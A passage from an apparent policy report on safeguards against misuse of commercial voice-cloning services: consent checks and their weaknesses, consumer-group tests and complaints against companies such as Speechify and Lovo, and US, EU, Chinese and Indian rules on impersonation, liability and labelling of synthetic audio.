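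To give spoken consent, the speaker records themselves reading out a set phrase. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes a version in which the company issues a new phrase for each request, and the phrase soon expires. Software transcribes the recording to check the words and compares the voice with the one in the sample. An old interview or voicemail greeting will not contain the right phrase, so this check is much harder to get around than a checkbox. However, the voice comparison is a form of speaker verification and has the same weaknesses as a bank's voice check. Even a genuine recording does not prove that the speaker understood how the customer would use the clone, or that nobody pressured them.

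Live recording requires the customer to record the sample during the session instead of supplying a file. If it works, it is evidence that the speaker was present, though the speaker may not have known what the recording was for. ElevenLabs writes on its safety page that a related check, voiceCAPTCHA, ensures that users of its high-fidelity cloning tool can clone only their own voice. That is stricter than requiring consent, because it also excludes a customer who wants to clone a willing colleague's voice.

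Requiring a spoken statement or a live recording excludes people who can no longer speak. Recreating a voice lost to illness is one of the most valuable uses of cloning, but the person may have only old recordings. A company that insists on a new recording has to turn these customers away or handle their requests by hand.

Some identity checks require only an email address, which proves almost nothing, while others require a payment card or an official document. Customers who have given their real names have more to lose if they misuse a clone. ElevenLabs considered much stricter checks after users of the forum 4chan posted clips that imitated celebrities during the company's public test phase. According to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, the options included payment details, full identification and a manual check of every cloning request.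 Full identification also requires honest customers to trust the company with their documents.

Some companies refuse to clone certain voices. ElevenLabs introduced its "no-go voices" before the 2024 elections, starting with candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain, and by 2025 the list covered hundreds of public figures. A company can enforce such a block without knowing anything about the customer, but the block protects only the people on the list. ElevenLabs' written rules are much broader. *An update on our preparation for elections* prohibits customers from imitating any political candidate or elected official, including mayors and school board members whose voices the software may not block.

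Blocks can also fail for people they should cover, as Michigan Public reported in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (May 2024). And a list of blocked voices won't include private individuals, such as a grandson whose voice a fraudster wants to use to deceive his grandmother.

Companies can also moderate what a clone says, using software that looks for phrases common in scams and either refuses to speak them or sends them to a human reviewer. This can catch a fraudster who has passed every earlier check, but the words alone are often ambiguous. A plea for bail money could come from a screenplay, and a request to call back on another number is ordinary. A filter like AudioGuard has more evidence to use because it analyzes the voice as well as the words.

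Finally, a company can keep records that link each recording to the account that made it. ElevenLabs says it can do this. Records do not prevent the first fraud, but they can help investigators find the person responsible and let the company close the account. They are of little use if the account holder gave a false name or the victim has no recording of the call to trace.

### Consumer Reports' test of six companies

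Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published the best-known comparison of these checks in March 2025. The report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

Brookman (2025) described the method to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The organisation chose free or cheap services that differed in their precautions. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each service, using publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four. The table combines Brookman's account with prices and details from NBC Miami.

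| Company | Check on consent | Name or email enough for an account | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| Descript | Spoken statement | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | No | $1 |

No company asked for both a spoken statement and more than a name or email address. Descript had the best check on the speaker but knew little about the customer. ElevenLabs asked for more information but took the customer's word about the speaker.

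Press reports disagreed on how many companies had failed. NBC included Resemble AI among five companies whose safeguards were easy to get around, but Consumer Reports credited it with making misuse harder. The researchers got past Resemble AI's check, but the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A check may still be worth having, even if an impostor can pass it, if it makes the clone worse.

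The assessment is good evidence of which checks each company had in early 2025. It used one employee's voice, so it is weak evidence of how often those checks would stop a determined impostor.

According to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*, ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, blocked public figures' voices and used voiceCAPTCHA, and that it was adding signed data about the origin of its audio files. This reply is consistent with Consumer Reports' finding. ElevenLabs describes voiceCAPTCHA as a check for its high-fidelity tool, and Consumer Reports probably used a quicker one, so the company could truthfully advertise voiceCAPTCHA while relying on a ticked box for the quicker tool.

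Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Claburn writes in The Register that several of the other companies also defended their practices to Consumer Reports. Claburn adds that PlayHT and Speechify had suggested pranks as a use for their voices, which does not fit well with rules against deception.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies have the speaker read a unique script and collect customers' names and card details. It also recommended watermarks, blocks on cloning influential people's voices, and filters for phrases common in scams. Most demandingly, it suggested that companies consider having their own staff supervise cloning instead of letting customers do it themselves. That would probably prevent much misuse, but it would also end the cheap, instant service that most of these companies sell.

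### The complaint about Speechify

Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate one of the same companies. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is dated 27 July. The federation announced the same day that it had filed the complaint (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

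The group opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of one private individual and one public figure. It makes these allegations about the results:

- Speechify required only an email address to open an account and did not verify the customer's identity.
- The company did nothing to confirm the statement that customers made when they ticked the consent box.
- A step that asked for a script to be read aloud looked like a check on consent but did not work as one.
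- The service cloned Joe Biden's voice, and the clone delivered the message from the 2024 New Hampshire robocalls.
- Speechify's voices read out texts modelled on well-known scams without any warning or refusal.

These remain one side's claims. The complaint includes screenshots and refers to a recording, so regulators could check much of it. It says that every scam text tested worked, but not how many were tested.

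The complaint's tests could show that a filter missed obvious cases, which would be serious enough, but they could not show that Speechify had no moderation at all, as the complaint suggests. For that claim, the group relies on the company's privacy policy and terms of service, which it reads as saying that nobody systematically reviews what users create.

The group also alleges that Speechify's marketing contradicted its rules. The terms of service prohibited deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, and customers had to confirm that they were not submitting a celebrity's or politician's voice. Yet the company promised on its website that users could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and promoted a Barack Obama voice simulator on its blog. Speechify evidently knew how to get a famous speaker's agreement, since it also offered voices licensed from Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth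 Paltrow.

According to the complaint, Speechify had not answered Consumer Reports' questions for the earlier assessment. On 13 August 2026, 17 days after the complaint, Speechify announced in its technical documentation that software developers who use its cloning service would have to submit a recording of the speaker reading a consent phrase. Previously, they had to supply only the speaker's name and email address. The company ended the old method on 23 September, rather than after its usual twelve months, saying that cloning a voice without checking the speaker's agreement was "a safety liability".

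The timing suggests that the complaint may have caused the change, but does not prove it. Speechify's documentation does not mention the complaint, and the company had other reasons to act. A US senator had questioned it about consent in April, and Speechify (2026) says it made a related change, a public tool that checks whether a recording carries the company's watermark, because of a California law.

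The new consent check addresses only part of the complaint. It applies to the developer interface, but the group tested the products that Speechify sells directly to the public, and it is unclear from the documentation whether those products now use the same check. Clones made under the old rules also continue to work, including any made without permission.

Other changes address misuse after a voice has been cloned. Developers can now choose to attach an identifier to each request, which lets Speechify block one abusive user of an app instead of the whole app. The company also says in its changelog that it moderates requests to the developer interface, and Oliff's *SpeechifyAI and our elections* describes safeguards against the use of its voices for election misinformation. Neither source shows how well the filters work.

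### Systems that companies hold back

Some companies have limited access to cloning instead of checking each request from the public. In March 2024 OpenAI presented Voice Engine, which it later used to turn written safety tests into speech, but gave access to only a small group of partners. Access was still limited a year later, according to Claburn. Microsoft decided not to release its cloning system VALL-E 2, citing the danger that people would use it to fool voice checks or impersonate someone.

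Restricting access lets a company examine each customer's purpose, which it can't do by having customers tick a box. In 2025, Microsoft and Google both offered custom voices to business customers through their cloud services, but required customers to be approved and to submit a recorded statement from the speaker. These requirements probably had little effect on the overall supply of clones, since customers could use another service that only required them to tick a box.

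OpenAI also relies on general rules about its products. Its *Usage policies* (November 2025) prohibit fraud, scams and impersonation. Such rules let a company close an account for misuse, but the company has to discover the misuse by other means.

### Rules for people who test the checks

Red teams test whether a service blocks forbidden uses by attempting them, which can break the service's rules. ElevenLabs' *Use Policy* treats even a failed attempt to violate it as a violation. A researcher would therefore need permission before trying to clone a blocked voice, even if the aim was to report the result to the company. The policy also allows ElevenLabs to require prior approval for uses with heightened risks.

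Some testers do get permission. In *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announces a partnership with ElevenLabs to share research on the risks of voice AI, including how well people can tell an AI from a human in live conversation. OpenAI also recruited outside red teamers for GPT-4o. These are individual agreements in which the company decides whom to admit, and they do not give other researchers a general right to test.

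Much of the public evidence about consent checks comes from Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America, which tested the services as customers would. If companies enforced their rules strictly against such testers, the public would learn less about whether the checks work. Consumer Reports has called for changes to laws that obstruct good-faith research of this kind.

A published exception for researchers would need limits, because an impostor could also claim to be testing. One reasonable limit would be to allow tests only with the voices of people who have agreed to take part. Researchers could then test a consent check, but they would need a separate arrangement with the company to test a block on public figures.

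### Whether cloning companies can control misuse

The case for making cloning companies responsible for preventing misuse depends on three premises: that misuse passes through hosted services, that checks would stop it there, and that the people refused would not simply clone the voice some other way. Suppose that *h* is the share of misuse that passes through hosted services, *s* is the share of this that the checks stop, and *m* is the share of those refused who succeed by other means. Total misuse then falls by:

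*h* × *s* × (1 − *m*)

If the values were 80, 60 and 50 per cent, misuse would fall by 24 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but three fairly favourable assumptions can still produce a modest result. Real values are hard to find. In 2025 the FTC did not even have specific data on voice cloning scams, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

There is some evidence that misuse involves hosted services. The New Hampshire robocall used ElevenLabs' software. Recorded Future (2023), a security company's report, described such platforms as lowering the barrier for inexperienced criminals and found criminals discussing using cloned voices to impersonate executives. Brookman told the Senate that scammers used commercially available tools rather than building their own in the vast majority of the cases he had described, some of which involved uses of AI other than cloning.

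That last observation proves less than it may seem to, because a person who downloads an open-weight model has not built a tool either. The known cases may also overstate the role of hosted services, because investigators can trace a company's account and payment records but may find nothing to trace when a model runs on a private computer. Hosted services are probably important, especially for people without technical skills, but their share of misuse is unknown.

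There is also little evidence that checks would stop misuse. Consumer Reports' findings support replacing the ticked box with a stronger check, but they don't measure how often that would prevent misuse.

Voice cloning companies could report how well their checks work. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and the video company VEED. Her letter to ElevenLabs (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) asked how many attempts at cloning without consent the company had detected, and how many of these it had caught only after the clone was made. It also asked what share of attempts to clone a blocked voice the company had stopped. Even full answers would leave out undetected attempts, but they would be far more informative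 than a list of safeguards.

The third premise is the weakest, because a refused customer may not need an open-weight model if only one company has a strict check and its competitors don't. According to the committee's letter, the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning platforms in 2024 and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. A check therefore does more good once most companies have it, which is an argument for a common requirement. Speechify's change also matters because it removed one of the easier options for developers.

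Even if every hosted service had perfect checks, people could still use open-weight models. In the same letter, Hassan cites researchers at the security company NCC Group, who found in 2025 that people with limited money and technical skill could get what they needed to clone voices in real time. This shows that customers refused by a hosted service could clone voices without one, but not how often they do.

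A company can do little to control a model after releasing it, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. The company had held back VALL-E 2, but in August 2025 it published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that could imitate voices, as open-source research software. In early September it disabled the public code repository, explaining that people had used the software in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could still use and share it, and Microsoft could not cut them off the way a hosted service can by closing an account.

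The case also counts against the first premise, since it suggests that at least some misuse already involved a model people could run themselves. Microsoft did not give enough detail to show whether the misuse included fraud, or how common it was.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, proposes building a "voice consent gate" into software that others can run. Its *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) includes example code, which could save work for developers who want to require consent. But whoever runs the software can leave the gate out.

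Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to The Register that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it worthwhile to press American companies to do better. The usual argument is that many people will give up if cloning takes more effort, though a determined minority will not. Installing and running a model is harder than using a website, and some would-be impostors will lack the skill or patience.

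Two cases fit this argument. The 4chan clips appeared soon after ElevenLabs opened its service to the public, so easy access seems to have attracted people who had not been cloning voices before. Steve Kramer had an acquaintance make the New Hampshire recording, which suggests he was not prepared to do the technical work himself. Neither case shows how much misuse falls when a company adds a check. A count of abusive clones before and after such a change would be much better evidence.

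A consent check adds work for each new voice, not for each call, so it should also affect some kinds of fraud more than others. A day of extra work would hardly have hindered the robocall campaign, which needed only one clone, or a theft as large as the one from Fideuram. But a fraudster who imitates a different grandchild for every family needs a new clone each time and may earn only a few thousand dollars from each success. Requiring the speaker's recorded consent is most likely to reduce this kind of fraud, where the imitated person isn't on any company's list of protected voices.

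Safeguards could also come from outside the cloning companies. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told IT Brew that videoconferencing companies should help protect people on their calls, and that regulators needed to take the threat seriously. Visar Berisha of Arizona State University expected that individual consumers would end up having to protect themselves, because he doubted that governments were willing to change policy.

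## What the law asks of those who make and use cloned voices

Governments have been more active than Berisha feared. Since 2024, lawmakers and regulators have aimed rules at three parties: the person who deceives someone with a voice, the company that supplies the software, and whoever has to label synthetic audio. Confusing these parties makes it hard to say whether cloning a voice is legal. For example, a company may lawfully make a clone even if it is illegal for anyone to use it for an unrequested phone call, and a properly labelled recording can still be part of a fraud.

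### People who deceive with a voice

Fraud is a crime whatever voice the fraudster uses, so prosecutors don't need a special law to charge someone who imitates a grandson to get bail money. The newer American rules mostly let regulators act against the call or the false identity itself.

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) quotes the Act's rule that, with some exceptions, nobody may call a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has expressly agreed beforehand. Similar limits apply to calls to mobile phones and emergency lines.

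Robocalls can legally use AI voices under the same restrictions as other recorded calls. The FCC (2024) overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made these voices "illegal" in robocalls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out a day later in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). Telemarketing calls that use them require the recipient's written agreement, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The restrictions also apply when a live agent controls the artificial voice, which may cover some uses of voice conversion.

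The telephone law requires consent from the person called, not from the person whose voice is cloned. A company that licenses an actor's voice still breaks the law if it uses that voice to call people who have not agreed. The telephone law does not prevent a company from calling willing customers in a voice it copied without permission, although other laws might.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A court could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", though that would be an odd reading of the word.

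The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024. It prohibits posing as a business or government body, or falsely claiming a connection with one, and it allows the FTC to seek civil penalties and refunds for victims. The rule covers impersonation by any method, including a cloned voice. It would apply to a caller who posed as a company's chief executive to deceive the accounts department, but not to one who posed as somebody's grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover the impersonation of individuals.

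Some states also punish making a voice clone. The Consumer Federation of America says Pennsylvania's digital forgery law penalises anyone who creates and distributes a computer-generated recording that closely resembles a real person without that person's consent. It says the offence can be a felony if the forger uses the recording for fraud or theft.

### Companies that supply the tools

A supplier can usually say that it did not know what a customer intended. To counter this defence, the FTC proposed in 2024 to make a company liable for providing goods or services that it knows, or has reason to know, will be used for unlawful impersonation.

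Which companies the rule covers depends on what "reason to know" means. Every cloning company knows that some customers are impostors, so if general awareness were enough, the rule would cover every company. If a company needed reason to suspect a particular customer, a service that asked its customers nothing might be legally safer than one that checked them carefully.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including simulations of it, against unauthorised commercial use. It also applies to anyone who makes available software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. An app built to imitate one singer would probably meet that test. A general cloning service can argue that its main purpose is narration or dubbing. The developer of an open-weight model can argue much the same, but the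 defence would have to rest on the model's purpose, because the test is the same whether or not the software is open.

The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right throughout the United States. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, according to a post on the blog AI Law and Policy. That version would outlaw a tool if its maker designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or marketed it for that purpose. A model that can copy anyone from a few seconds of speech is not designed around any identified person, so the bill would probably not cover the most widely useful cloning tools unless their makers advertised them for impersonation.

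The Consumer Federation of America's complaint about Speechify relies mainly on the FTC's existing power to stop unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. People can hardly avoid having their voices copied from a public video, so the dispute is likely to be about benefits. Cloning has many benefits, but the federation points out that effective safeguards exist. A regulator would then have to weigh the injury against the benefits of omitting a consent check, mainly speed and convenience, which are much smaller than those of cloning as a whole.

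The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from marketing AI systems intended to produce realistic sexual depictions of identifiable people without consent. It also bans marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material if the company has not taken reasonable precautions. A realistic depiction can consist of a person's voice. The precautions expected after misuse depend on how the company distributes the system, including whether it is open source. The prohibition does not cover cloned voices used in scams, such as calls asking for bail money.

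### The actors who sued Lovo

The fullest American ruling on a cloned voice concerns two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. They allege that people working for the cloning company Lovo hired them through the freelance website Fiverr without naming the company. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings it promised to use for "research purposes only", and Sage $400 for what it called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 they heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo had been selling clones of the two actors under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lovo replied that it had permission for everything it had done.

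In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case, but Judge Paul Oetken dismissed only part of it. The table gives the outcome of the main claims.

| Claim | Outcome, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| New York's law on commercial use of a person's voice | Continued |
| State consumer protection law | Continued |
| Breach of contract | Continued |
| Copyright: Lovo used Sage's own recording in its marketing | Continued |
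| Copyright: Lovo trained its software on the recordings | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| Copyright: the software's output imitates the actors | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed |

Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. The Copyright Act expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however closely. In Lehrman v. Lovo, a suit by voice actors against a company that sells AI-generated voices, Judge Oetken saw no reason to treat imitation by software differently. He dismissed the actors' copyright claim over AI training because they had not explained, even in general terms, what the training involved or what Lovo had copied.

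New York's Civil Rights Law requires a living person's written consent before anyone uses their voice for advertising or trade. Lovo argued that the law didn't protect living people from digital replicas, because the state had added "digital replicas" to it only for dead people. Oetken rejected this because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, and the same reasoning applied to voices. He also found that the law applied even though the clones had fictitious names.

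Judge Oetken also considered the one-year limit for suing, which normally runs from first publication. Lovo had published some of the material well before that one-year window. But its software could produce new speech in the actors' voices every day, and Oetken thought each use might plausibly count as a new publication. If other courts agree, a company could remain open to lawsuits for as long as it sells a clone.

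At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling settled which claims the actors could pursue, not what Lovo did. The case may never go further. The actors rewrote the training claim, but Lovo argues in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the new version is also speculative. In May 2026 Lovo filed for bankruptcy and Oetken paused the case, less than three weeks before a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo listed assets of $245,224, so even if the actors won, it could pay little to a large group of performers.

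The ruling is also less useful against a service that clones any voice its customers upload. Lovo chose the actors, made the clones and sold them in its own catalogue, so it was using their voices in trade. A company like Speechify could argue that the customer, rather than the company, was using the voice.

Other cases may clarify how close an imitation has to be. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge allowed the former radio host David Greene to proceed with a lawsuit against Google over a voice in its NotebookLM software. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes a similar early ruling on the music generator Suno, whose users can allegedly type an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist.

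### Whether Section 230 protects a voice generator

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the victim can generally sue the user but not the website. The Consumer Federation of America expects Speechify to invoke this protection and argues that it does not apply.

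The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A Speechify customer supplies a short sample and some text, and the company's software turns the sample into a voice model and generates new speech. On this argument, Speechify is at least partly the creator, so the information does not come only from someone else.

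The federation relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The website in that case made users state discriminatory housing preferences through drop-down menus. The federation also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court allowed a lawsuit over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. That claim concerned the product's design, not anything a user had published. Similarly, the federation says it objects to Speechify's own decision to sell cloning without proper checks.

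Speechify could answer that the customer chooses the voice and writes every word. The court in *Roommates.com* distinguished menus that required discrimination from neutral tools that users could put to unlawful use. Speechify's software does not require anyone to copy a voice without consent or to invent an arrest. The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect, because a driver can crash while using the speed feature even if nobody sees a message, whereas a cloned voice does its harm through what the listener hears.

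This defence is stronger for text-to-speech than for a chatbot that composes its own answers, but it works best against claims about what the voice says. If a customer has a clone make a false statement about voting, the falsehood comes from the customer. But Speechify's software creates the resemblance to a real person, which makes the lie in a family emergency scam believable. The defence is weakest against the charge that Speechify presented an ineffective consent check as a real one, because the company designed and described that check itself.

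Section 230 also leaves intellectual property law intact. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether that includes state laws protecting a person's voice or likeness, so the same claim under a law like Tennessee's might be barred in one part of the country but not in another. The federation sent its complaint to regulators, so a judge would consider these arguments only if a regulator sued.

### Labels on synthetic audio

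Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on the makers and users of synthetic audio. A provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must mark the system's output so that software can recognise it as artificial. An inaudible watermark could satisfy this requirement, but it would not help a person listening on the telephone recognise the voice as artificial.

A deployer, meaning someone who uses an AI system professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the European Commission's final guidelines count audio as a deepfake if it resembles an existing person and would falsely appear authentic. An audiobook in an invented voice would therefore normally need the provider's mark but not the deployer's disclosure.

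These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The regulation that amended the Act in July gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add marks, an extension that has now ended. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out both dates. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that the accompanying code of practice calls for several layers of marking.

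An open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 50. Conventus Law reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state this explicitly. But the Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them, so a developer who publishes only a model's parameters could argue that the duty falls on whoever builds them into a working product.

People who use AI privately have no duty to disclose, but the draft guidelines did not extend this exception to public deepfakes that affect matters of public interest, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*. Conventus Law gives the example of someone who shares a fake of the local mayor on social media to criticise a policy.

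China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are stricter about audible labels. Services that generate speech for the public must add a spoken notice or a recognisable rhythm at the beginning, end or another suitable point of the audio, or show a clear notice in the interface where it plays. They must also record the audio's origin in the file's metadata. A user can request a file without the audible notice, but the service must then explain the user's own duty to label it and must itself keep a record for at least six months.

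India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) summarises the changes as stronger requirements for labelling and traceability. Online services that let people create realistic synthetic audio must put a spoken disclosure at the start of the audio and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata in the file. Large social media companies must also ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer.

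Both countries' rules apply mostly to services, so they do little to regulate open-weight models. A company that builds a public voice generator on such a model must label its output. That duty does not appear to apply to a developer who only publishes the model's parameters, or to someone who runs the model at home and plays the output over the phone. China also requires people who publish synthetic content online to declare it and forbids them to remove labels maliciously, but a fraudster who uses a cloned voice in a phone call has no reason to publish it online.

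### Testing, research and consent

None of these laws contains a general exemption for red teaming. The AI Act comes closest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, so a developer can test an unreleased voice model with thousands of synthetic recordings without marking each one. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes systems made solely for scientific research, but according to Mondaq, the draft guidelines applied the transparency duties once anyone used the output outside research.

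These rules are hard to reconcile with an authorised test of a company's own staff, because disclosing that the cloned voice is artificial would ruin the test. Article 50 has an exception for uses that the law authorises in order to detect or prevent crime, but a private contract probably does not count as such authorisation. In the July 2026 regulation, lawmakers did accept red teaming as a legitimate reason to use an AI system that can produce child sexual abuse material, where national law allows this, to test whether the system complies with the new prohibition.

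The same regulation affects tests of how well a system treats different speakers. It gives more organisations limited permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not do the job, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A team that wants to label real speakers by ethnicity would therefore have to explain why synthetic voices are not good enough. The experiments with mislabelled and neutralised accents would help the team explain this.

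Some research is protected in the United States because each law has a limited scope. New York's law covers only advertising and trade, so it usually wouldn't apply to an academic experiment, but it might apply to a security company that played a client's cloned voice in a sales presentation. Tennessee's law and the 2025 version of NO FAKES make exceptions for scholarship, but it is uncertain whether a court would count a commercial security test as scholarship. The telephone law applies even when the caller has good intentions. A firm that plans to call employees' mobile phones in a synthetic voice should first get their consent, without telling them when the calls will come.

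A careful tester would get a real person's written consent before cloning their voice, even where no statute clearly requires it. In the EU, data protection law still applies to work that the AI Act excludes, so the tester also needs a lawful basis for processing the recordings.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows how much the wording of consent can matter. Lehrman asked whether the company would use his recordings for anything beyond its research project, and was told in a chat message that it would not. Judge Oetken held that such messages could plausibly form a binding contract, and that permission for academic research did not cover training a commercial product. A tester seeking consent should therefore state what the clone will say, who will hear it, whether anyone will publish it and when the team will delete it.

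A tester who needs only a variety of voices can avoid most of these legal requirements by using stock voices, if the supplier obtained them properly. Customers who chose the stock voice Kyle Snow could not tell from its name that the voice belonged to Paul Lehrman.
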